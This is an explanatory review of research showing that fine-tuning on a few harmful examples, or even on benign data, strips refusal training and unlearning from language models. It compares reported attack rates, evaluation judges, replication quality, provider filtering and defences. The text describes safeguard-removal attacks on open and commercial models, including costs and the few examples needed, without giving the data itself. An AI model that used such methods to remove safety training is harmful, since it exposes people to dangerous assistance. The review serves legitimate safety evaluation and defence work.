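# How Further Training Undoes Safety Fine-Tuning and Unlearning, and How Well the Finding Has Been Reproduced

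## Refusal training, unlearning and what counts as a replication

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering legal questions. Since 2023, many studies have reported that a little fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards developers build into models, sometimes unintentionally. The safeguards studied are refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning, which edits a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as knowledge about dangerous viruses, while keeping the rest.

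### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text. They run it over a large body of writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Few developers publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge and one for long documents. The three stages took about 47 days for the larger model.

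The resulting model continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. A second phase, post-training, took about nine days. The model first imitates example answers, then learns to prefer the better of two answers, and finally practises on tasks that earn it a numerical reward, which is called reinforcement learning. For the smaller of the Olmo models that reason step by step, the imitation stage used 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, about 4%, came from data sets that the developers list under safety. In the preference stage, the share was about 6% of 200,000 examples. Refusal training is a small part of a long process, at least in this model. Commercial developers rarely give such counts.

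OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it outright, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). With GPT-5, the company changed the reward. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A severe violation therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a cautious partial answer can still get a substantial one. A model trained this way may respond to a dubious request with general information and no apology, and a test that only checks for refusals will misclassify that response.

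Either way, the training changes what the model does with a request. It gives no assurance that the underlying knowledge has gone.

### What unlearning adds

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say that the edited model should neither exhibit nor retain what a given set of examples demonstrates, and that it should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. The examples to remove form the forget set, and those to preserve form the retain set. Unlearning is attractive for safety because a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, can extract information the model still has but should not be able to extract information it has truly unlearned.

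Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give a worked example of a method. Their forget set for biology consists of research papers, and their retain set is general encyclopaedia text. Training then minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a "novice" direction. Li and colleagues find this direction by comparing the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice in a field with its activations when a prompt calls it an expert. The retain term penalises any change from the original activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

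Researchers use the word "unlearning" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Position* (2026) finds the word applied to methods that suppress certain outputs, scramble internal representations or overwrite particular facts, and to methods that train a model to reply "I don't know". The last kind is close to refusal training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most methods based on ordinary gradient training at the lowest level of its scale, "behavioral suppression", meaning that the answers disappear under standard prompts but the knowledge may persist in the parameters. If that is right, refusal training and unlearning differ more in aim than in what current methods achieve, and it would be less surprising if the same further training undid both.

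Barez and colleagues stress the further difficulty that removing a capability, unlike deleting one person's details, is an open-ended task, because a model may rebuild hazardous knowledge from harmless facts it still holds.

### What fine-tuning does to the parameters

Suppose a finished model has parameters θ, and someone supplies m examples, each with a system prompt s (standing instructions), a user message u and a target answer a. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes the target answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, one of the early studies of the problem, write it as

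minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), for i = 1 to m

This formula has no equivalent of the retain term in unlearning, which rewards the model for keeping what it learned before, so earlier behaviour survives only to the extent that training on the new examples doesn't change it. The formula is also the same whatever the target answers contain. If they are refusals, it trains the model to refuse, and *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives an objective of exactly this form for unlearning methods that work by refusal.

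Full fine-tuning may alter every parameter. Many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe it in *LoRA*, the method freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W = W₀ + BA. For the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

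Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its parameters at will. Other companies keep the parameters private and sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples and the company runs the training on its own machines, so it can screen both the data and the resulting model.

### How researchers score the outcome

To measure refusal, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually automatic, decides which responses are harmful. The harmful-response rate, also called the harmfulness rate or attack success rate, is the share of requests that get a response judged harmful. Qi and colleagues gathered 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 then read the policy, the request and the response, and scored the response from 1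 (the model declines) to 5 (it fulfils the request completely). Their rate counts only responses that scored 5.

Four authors checked this judge by hand on 400 responses. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.539 on the five-point scale and 0.792 when they reduced the scores to harmful or harmless with a cutoff at 3. The second figure shows good agreement, but the headline rate does not use that cutoff.

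A cruder judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "unethical" and counts any response without one as harmful. It therefore counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer ends by calling the act "unethical", and it counts an obvious joke as a successful attack.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the evaluator. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same responses from two models. Under an attack that seldom worked, the rate for one model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and changing one evaluator's cutoff moved the pooled rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two evaluators also gave different answers about which model was more vulnerable. Under a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model and mostly succeeds, the rate for one model ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%. The second attack was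 nevertheless far more effective according to all eight evaluators. The choice of evaluator therefore doesn't call into question a jump from almost no harmful responses to a large majority, though it does affect the jump's exact size. A rise of a few percentage points, however, may depend on which evaluator was used.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited automatic judges against 6,442 responses with human labels. It found that in adversarial tests the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and that they tended to overstate the attacker's success. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement that Qi and colleagues measured. The difference may be partly due to the audit's use of many kinds of attack, and it is uncertain how far its figure applies to models after plain fine-tuning. Comparing a model before and after training with the same judge is safer than relying on comparisons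 between papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons of attack success rates are between rates that measure different things.

Tests of knowledge look simpler. The usual one is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity built by Li and colleagues. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. The first version had 4,157 questions; *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, with 1,273 for biology, 1,987 for cybersecurity and 408 for chemistry. The score is the percentage correct, and random guessing gives 25%. A successful unlearning method lowers the WMDP score towards 25% and leaves the score about the same on a general test such as MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions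 in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues count whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as its answer, so the model cannot write out a refusal.

A model can score above the 25% floor without knowing any biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct in 42% of the biology questions. A model that regained only the habit of picking the longest answer could therefore climb from 25% to about 42% and appear to have recovered some virology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) identifies 405 biology questions, nearly a third, that three models all answered correctly without seeing the question, and sets them aside to leave 868 sounder ones. A low score also does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since a model may hold information that its answers do not reveal.

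### Four separate claims

The general statement that further training undoes safeguards contains four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next:

1. Harmful fine-tuning, that is, training on examples that answer harmful requests, removes refusals, and a few examples are enough.
2. Benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content such as general instructions or school mathematics, weakens refusals as well.
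3. Knowledge that an unlearning method has suppressed returns quickly after further training. Researchers call this relearning.
4. Safeguards whose designers built them to survive further training do not survive it.

A model can be expected to imitate harmful examples, so the claim about harmful fine-tuning is interesting mainly for how few examples it takes and whether the model then answers requests very different from those it was trained on. The claim about benign fine-tuning is that it can weaken safety training by accident. This effect may be modest, which makes the choice of judge used to score the responses more important.

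Relearning results can be hard to interpret. If the new training data contain the test answers, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned them afresh, as any model would. Experiments are more informative when they train on data without those answers, or compare how quickly the model relearns the knowledge with how quickly a model that never had it learns it.

The claim about purpose-built safeguards concerns tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's parameters or internal activations. This claim can never be settled, because designers keep proposing new safeguards and each needs its own test. Designers also tend to test against the attacks they had in mind, so re-tests by other people are especially important.

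### Direct and conceptual replication

The vocabulary for repeating studies comes largely from psychology. *Direct replication*, a glossary entry from FORRT, a project on open and reproducible research, says that the term has no widely agreed technical meaning, but generally describes it as collecting new data while following the original methods as closely as possible. For language models, this would naturally mean repeating a study with the same model, data and method. According to *Replication Studies*, a chapter of an online textbook, the first purpose of such a repeat is to catch false positives and false negatives. In this field, these include results caused by programming mistakes and lucky training runs.

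A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different model, data set or measure. Crandall and Sherman (2016) allow the study design, the population sampled and almost everything else to differ, as long as the idea under test stays the same. According to FORRT's *Conceptual replication*, the usual purpose is to find the conditions that limit an effect. A success shows that the effect extends beyond the original case, but a failure is harder to interpret. If a second team changes both the model and the judge and finds no effect, either change could be responsible, or the first result could have been wrong.

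Most follow-up papers fall between the two, and many are not fully independent of one another. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, a wider group than the fine-tuning studies. Fifty-three took their list of harms from earlier work, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness, and only five developed their own. The request set they reused most often was AdvBench, which has 520 requests and dates from 2023. Wan and colleagues used it too, and one of their two models was Llama-2-7B-chat, the open-weight model that Qi and colleagues had fine-tuned three years earlier.

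Papers that use the same models, request sets or judges can share the same errors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. If a popular judge scores fluent nonsense as dangerous advice, the error will affect every paper that relies on that judge. If the refusals of Llama-2-7B-chat are unusually fragile, twenty papers about that model won't show whether other models are as fragile. The shortcuts in the WMDP biology questions affect every unlearning study that uses the full set. Agreement among such papers is still useful evidence, because when separate teams write their own training code and reach the same result, a bug in one team's code is an unlikely explanation. But the number of different models, request sets and judges is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of papers.

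Replication also depends on access to the original model. Anyone can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, because the released parameters stay the same. But a company can alter or retire the model behind its fine-tuning service, after which outsiders can test the claim only on a different model.

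## Experiments with a few harmful examples

Most research on harmful fine-tuning builds on a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues on two models that refused almost every harmful request. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the fine-tuned models on their set of 330 requests in 11 categories, using GPT-4 to judge the answers.

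Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave responses with the top harmfulness score to 1.8% of the requests. This rose to 88.8% after fine-tuning on 10 examples, and was 87.0% after 50 and 91.8% after 100. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples, and was 80.3% with 50 and 80.0% with 100. Neither model changed much between 50 and 100 examples. The 10-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

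The team gave each model the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the jump. They also removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. The judge is unlikely to have caused the jump by exaggerating harm, because it found almost nothing harmful in the original models' responses.

None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had become generally willing to comply and were not just repeating answers they had learned. Ten examples could not have taught them the information needed to answer 330 requests about fraud, malware and nine other subjects. The models had that information from their earlier training, and refusal training had only kept them from using it. Qi and colleagues conclude that the refusal training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

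### Repeats on other models

Four other teams reported similar results before the end of 2023. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning eight open-weight models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covers three sizes of Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The other two teams used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) covers both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

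Three papers from 2026 extend the experiment to newer open-weight models. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful examples, *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) used 10, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 300. All three propose a defence and use the undefended result as a baseline. This gives the researchers some interest in a high rate, because a defence looks better against a strong attack.

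The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. Lermen and colleagues measured refusals, so their row gives the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10; 100 | 1.8% | 88.8%; 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10; 100 | 0.3% | 50.0%; 80.0% |
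| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 | 0–25.5% | 98.0–99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Withheld | 5% | 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10; 100 | 63.7% | 89.6%; 91.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 1.5% | 95.5% |
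| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100 | 23.6% | 98.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 12.1% | 98.8% |
| Asif and Amiri | Gemma-2-9B | 10 | – | 67.5–74.0% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | – | 69.0–75.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 300 | – | 97.0–98.5% |

None of these is a strict replication. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' Llama-2-7B-Chat run, which used the same model, number of examples and 330 requests as Qi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 95.2%, compared with 80.0% in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The cause of the gap is unclear because Zhang and colleagues used a different judge, a classifier built for this purpose, and may also have trained the model differently. The two papers share an author, Ruoxi Jia.

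Pelrine and colleagues repeated the runs with 10 and 100 examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using their own training data and testing on the AdvBench requests. The fine-tuned models answered 89.6% and 91.9% of the requests, almost the same as Qi's rates. The match is partly luck, because Pelrine and colleagues worded the test prompts in a way that made refusal less likely, and even the original model answered 63.7% of them. Their results therefore confirm the rate after fine-tuning but not the size of the increase.

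The studies are strong conceptual replications. They cover models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and several smaller developers, and the teams used different training data, request sets and judges. The result does not depend on one flawed automatic judge, because people did some of the judging. For Zhan's GPT-4 responses, one author generated the texts and another labelled them without knowing which model wrote them. Yang's team filtered responses automatically and then checked the rest by hand.

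### How few examples are enough

With 100 or more harmful examples, every model in the table answered at least 80% of the requests, and most answered over 95%. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model answered 0% of the requests before this fine-tuning, 93.0% after 50 examples, 99.5% after 100 and 100% after 500. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for that model's safety training. Zhan and colleagues found that about 30 of their 340 examples were enough to bring GPT-4's rate close to 100%, although with so few examples, more of the answers were only partly harmful.

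With ten examples the results vary more, from 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat to about 89% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asif and Amiri's figures are in between, at around 70%. They tested each model on three request sets and found similar rates on all three. However, the share of responses with the top harmfulness score is identical for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set (67.0%, 65.5% and 69.0%), which is very unlikely for two different models, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, even a rough figure of 70% would be a very large rise from the 1.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the original Llama-3.1-8B on another request set.

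Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is enough to remove most refusals from the models tested. Using only ten still seriously weakens refusals, though how much depends on the model and the training.

### How far the change spreads

Testing a model on categories of request left out of its training is stricter than testing it on new requests alone. Yang and colleagues left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of their training data and drew all 200 test requests from these three categories. The rates of 98.0% to 99.5% in the table are for these requests. Although the training examples were in English, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model also answered 98.5% of the requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from 19.5% and 19.0% before the training. Lermen and colleagues left copyright violations out of their training data, and their model still refused only 1.9% of 886 requests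 that included them.

Tian and colleagues tested whether harmful examples from one field affect refusals in another. They fine-tuned a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on three sets of 300 examples. Two sets were about harmful code, and the third contained general harmful requests. The general set weakened the model's refusals of malicious programming requests the most, with compliance rates between 91.6% and 98.5% on three tests, so a provider could not predict the damage from the subject of the training data.

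The GPT-4 experiment provides weaker evidence that the effect extends beyond the training distribution. Zhan and colleagues drew their 59 test requests at random from the same two collections as the training requests, so many of them closely resembled requests the model had been trained on. When they wrote 16 more demanding requests, on matters such as theft and malware, the fine-tuned model answered 10 and refused 6, which suggests that refusal had weakened outside the training distribution but had not vanished.

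### Whether the models still work

Several teams tested general ability before and after fine-tuning, because a model that answers everything with nonsense isn't dangerous, yet a careless judge might still score it as harmful. On the general test MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from 62% to 63% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 81.3%. The average score of Yang's eight models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning also hardly changed. Two human raters judged 76% of the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to the held-out requests extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful.

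*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a fine-tuned version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model that refused only 1.7% of requests and got a harmfulness score above 93%. When the team read its responses, they found that the model had stopped reasoning step by step and that its answers were considerably worse. The automatic judge had not detected either change. A nearly perfect harmful-response rate can therefore overstate how much a model could help someone commit a crime.

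The opposite error also occurs. Yang and colleagues noticed that some responses opened with a refusal and then answered the question anyway. Tian and colleagues counted such cases after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code. The model began a refusal with a probability of at least 90% on 32 requests, and it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would miss much of this damage.

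### Where the effect is harder to produce

*Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that removing Llama-3's refusals took stronger training than removing Llama-2's. Llama-3 was somewhat worse at refusing to begin with, so a model's initial refusal rate is a poor guide to how easily it loses its refusals. Someone who repeated the Llama-2 experiment exactly on Llama-3 would find a smaller effect and might wrongly conclude that the newer model is robust.

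*Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing safety training from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-8B agree with this, as do Asif and Amiri's.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, object more generally that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with a single group of settings, because training is expensive, and that the results are hard to compare across papers. A single run doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance. This hardly matters for the main claim, since chance would not take one model after another from a few per cent to over 90%, but it does matter for finer comparisons, such as whether Llama is more fragile than Qwen or whether 100 examples do more damage than 50. For this reason,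 standardised tests such as *TamperBench* (2026) subject many models to the same attacks.

### Models behind a fine-tuning service

Outsiders can test less on a company's fine-tuning service. They choose the training examples, the length of the training and little else besides, and they can prompt the resulting model but not inspect its internals. They cannot see whether the company has filtered the data or added some of its own. If a result changes from one month to the next, they cannot tell whether a new filter, a new model or a new training method is the cause.

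The early experiments on OpenAI's service nevertheless give a rough picture of how its screening developed. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that the company's checks had flagged none of their 100 openly harmful examples. In their own tests on the same data, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, given the company's usage policy, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. A much better filter was therefore already possible. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

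Zhan and colleagues ran their GPT-4 experiment in November 2023 as part of a testing programme with OpenAI. After they disclosed the result, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, but Zhan's training data still passed. By December the filter was stricter. Pelrine and colleagues found that it blocked Zhan's data set and rejected their own sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4. OpenAI accepted the same sets for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stricter filter is good for safety, but it made the original GPT-4 experiment impossible to repeat within about a month, so the 94.9% is a single result that outsiders cannot check.

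Openly harmful data is relatively easy for a provider to catch. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a provider can catch it when the customer uploads it, during training, or when testing the finished model. But several teams, including Qi's, have removed refusals with data that passed the provider's screening. Qi and colleagues also found that training on entirely harmless data weakened refusals, though by less, and no filter for harmful content would stop such data.

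The broadest published test of commercial fine-tuning services is by Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI and its partners. In February 2025 they reported results for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all three scored above 80% and refused very few requests. The score also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, so it isn't the same measure as the harmful-response rates in the table.

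The team used a stronger procedure than plain fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Their result shows that the three companies' safeguards could fail, but not that ten or a hundred ordinary examples would have been enough. It is also not fully independent of the 2023 work, because Pelrine and Adam Gleave worked on both. This one group's report is the main evidence about Anthropic's and Google's services.

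Murphy and colleagues argue that a simple filter on the finished model's output would have stopped their attack. Only a company that runs the model itself can use such a filter. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the three companies have since adopted these filters, and a result from February 2025 does not show whether their current services have the same weakness. Most of the documented changes date from late 2023, when OpenAI started to reject the data sets that researchers had shown it.

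### Adding refusals to the training

A provider can also leave the customer's data unchanged and add its own examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing refusals into the set of 100 harmful examples. Ten refusals reduced the harmful-response rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 50 to 26.4%, and 100 to 23.0%.

This is a large improvement, but 23.0% is still almost thirteen times the original model's rate of 1.8%. Doubling the number of refusals from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by only another 3.4 percentage points, so adding more probably would not have closed the gap. Qi and colleagues had expected the shortfall because OpenAI had trained the original model with human feedback on its responses, a more elaborate process than imitating a few written refusals.

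Zhang and colleagues got a much better result by completing the harmful fine-tuning first and then training the damaged model on a single refusal, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.5% to 0.0%. Mistral-7B went from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. The models kept what they had learned from harmless data in the same training. Results varied with the refusal used. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals left a rate of at most 0.3%, while refusals about one particular topic left between 0.6% and 16.4%.

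If this holds up, refusals are as easy to restore as to remove, which fits the view that both kinds of training change something fairly superficial. The contrast with Qi's 23.0% is hard to interpret, though, because the two experiments differ in the models, the judge and the choice of refusals as well as the order of training. A test that changed only the order, with one model and one judge, would show how much of the improvement comes from training on the refusal last.

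Two other defences act during the customer's training. Tian and colleagues train the model on eight fixed refusals throughout and penalise it for beginning its responses to those requests differently from the original model. On average, this lowered the harmful-response rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and the resulting models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests. Asif and Amiri limit how much training can change the internal activations associated with refusal. Harmful-response rates after ten harmful examples stayed at or below 3%, but the restriction also made the models learn less. Gemma-2-9B solved 60.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

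In each case, the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks against it. All of these methods, from Qi's mixed-in refusals to Zhang's single refusal, work only if whoever runs the training wants the model to keep refusing. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose them on its customers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave them out.

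## Experiments with harmless training data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on data sets commonly used to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly consist of general instructions with answers. LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about images, so the team connected Llama-2-7b-Chat to an image encoder to train on it. Each run made one pass through its data set, and the team used the officially recommended training settings for Llama-2. The harmful-response rate rose in all five runs.

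| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0% → 18.8% |

These increases were far smaller than those after harmful fine-tuning, where 100 examples raised both models' rates to 80% or more. In both models, refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

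He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, came close to repeating the Llama-2 runs. Peter Henderson had also worked on the original experiment. They trained the same model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, and did each run five times with different random seeds. The average rate rose from 0% to 34.6% with Alpaca and 44.8% with Dolly. These increases are two to four times the original effect, and Dolly was now the more damaging data set. The requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers with instructions to score vague or repetitive ones lower, so a more lenient judge probably doesn't explain the higher rates. The near-repeat confirms that Llama-2's refusals weaken, but how much they weaken remains uncertain.

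Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that training Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also weakened its refusals, as Fraser and colleagues report. Their paper, *Keeping LLMs Aligned after Fine-tuning*, is mainly about the prompt template, the fixed wording placed around each request. They advise developers to fine-tune without a safety prompt and to add one when the model is in use. Even before any further training, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmful-response rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% in Qi's experiments, depending on the system prompt. Studies may therefore get different rates just because they use different prompts.

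### Which harmless examples do the damage

Luxi He and colleagues tested whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an average attack success rate of 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. Training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations raised the rate to 71.0%, slightly above the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. The most damaging selection from Dolly reached 53.3%, though with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

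Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics, and random mathematics problems did more damage than random general instructions. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) also found that mathematics was the most damaging of three kinds of data. After a Llama-2 model was trained with LoRA, its harmful-response rate was 66.0% for training on GSM8K mathematics problems, 46.4% for programming tasks, and only 6.2% for judging whether film reviews were positive.

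Experiments on newer models do not show this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and afterwards only 3% of its responses to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase. Training on ordinary Alpaca data had almost no effect on three models' average scores on Qi's harmfulness scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.01 to 1.13, while Llama-3.2-3B ended at 1.04 and Qwen3-4B at 1.00. Even He's 100 selected examples raised Llama-3.1-8B only to 1.59 and Qwen3-4B to 1.04. The paper is mainly about a more damaging data set, which looks stronger when these baseline scores are low, so the team benefits from low scores, whereas people who propose a defence benefit from high ones.

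The models' earlier safety training may explain part of the difference. Alssum and colleagues started with the version of Llama-2 that has no refusal training and trained it to refuse using 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to refuse through a longer, multi-stage process. Refusals may be easier to lose when a model learns them by briefly training to imitate examples.

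### Random seeds and repeated tests

Fraser and colleagues measured how much the results vary from run to run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds for each combination, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with a control experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests in 44 categories and uses a judge to decide whether a response substantially helps with the request.

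Harm rose above the original model's level for every combination of model and data. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. That gap, about 40 requests, is larger than many of the reported differences between defences.

Randomness also enters when a model writes its answers. Testing one fine-tuned model five times gave five different rates, and the spread was generally wider than for the original models. When the team made word choice more random, the average rate rose for Llama but not for Mistral. In one case, a model rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

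The control experiment tested whether training itself causes the damage, regardless of content. The team kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own. Training on these raised harm far less than training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly questions lowered it. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from content or format that is new to the model.

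These models may not have been instruction-tuned before the experiment. The paper says both were, but its links lead to files named Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the names of the base versions, which have had only pretraining. Alssum and colleagues used the same Mistral file as a base model and gave it safety training themselves. If Fraser's team also used base models, there was little refusal training to undo, and the rise in harm would mostly show a text predictor learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones. The control experiment would also have a second explanation, because a base model's own answers would teach it little about following instructions. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy, so its finding that harm rose in every case is weak evidence about refusals. The warning about seeds is better supported, because He's runs also varied widely, and they used Llama-2-7b-Chat,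 which certainly had refusal training.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, and the model became safer on average with both data sets. Qi's team had found the opposite for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the company released the fine-tuned model to the customer. OpenAI may also have added safeguards during training or use, so the result shows little about what the harmless data would have done alone.

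### Two results from 2026 that disagree

Three of Fraser's co-authors took part in a larger study the following year, using models they clearly identify as instruction-tuned. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers choose training settings too arbitrarily. A developer fine-tunes a model to do some task well and would keep the version that does it best. The team therefore trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, tried several LoRA settings, and selected the most accurate checkpoint. They sent each model 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and judged the responses using Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

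Harm generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. The table gives the percentage of responses judged harmful before training and at the most accurate checkpoint for each task. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
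| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
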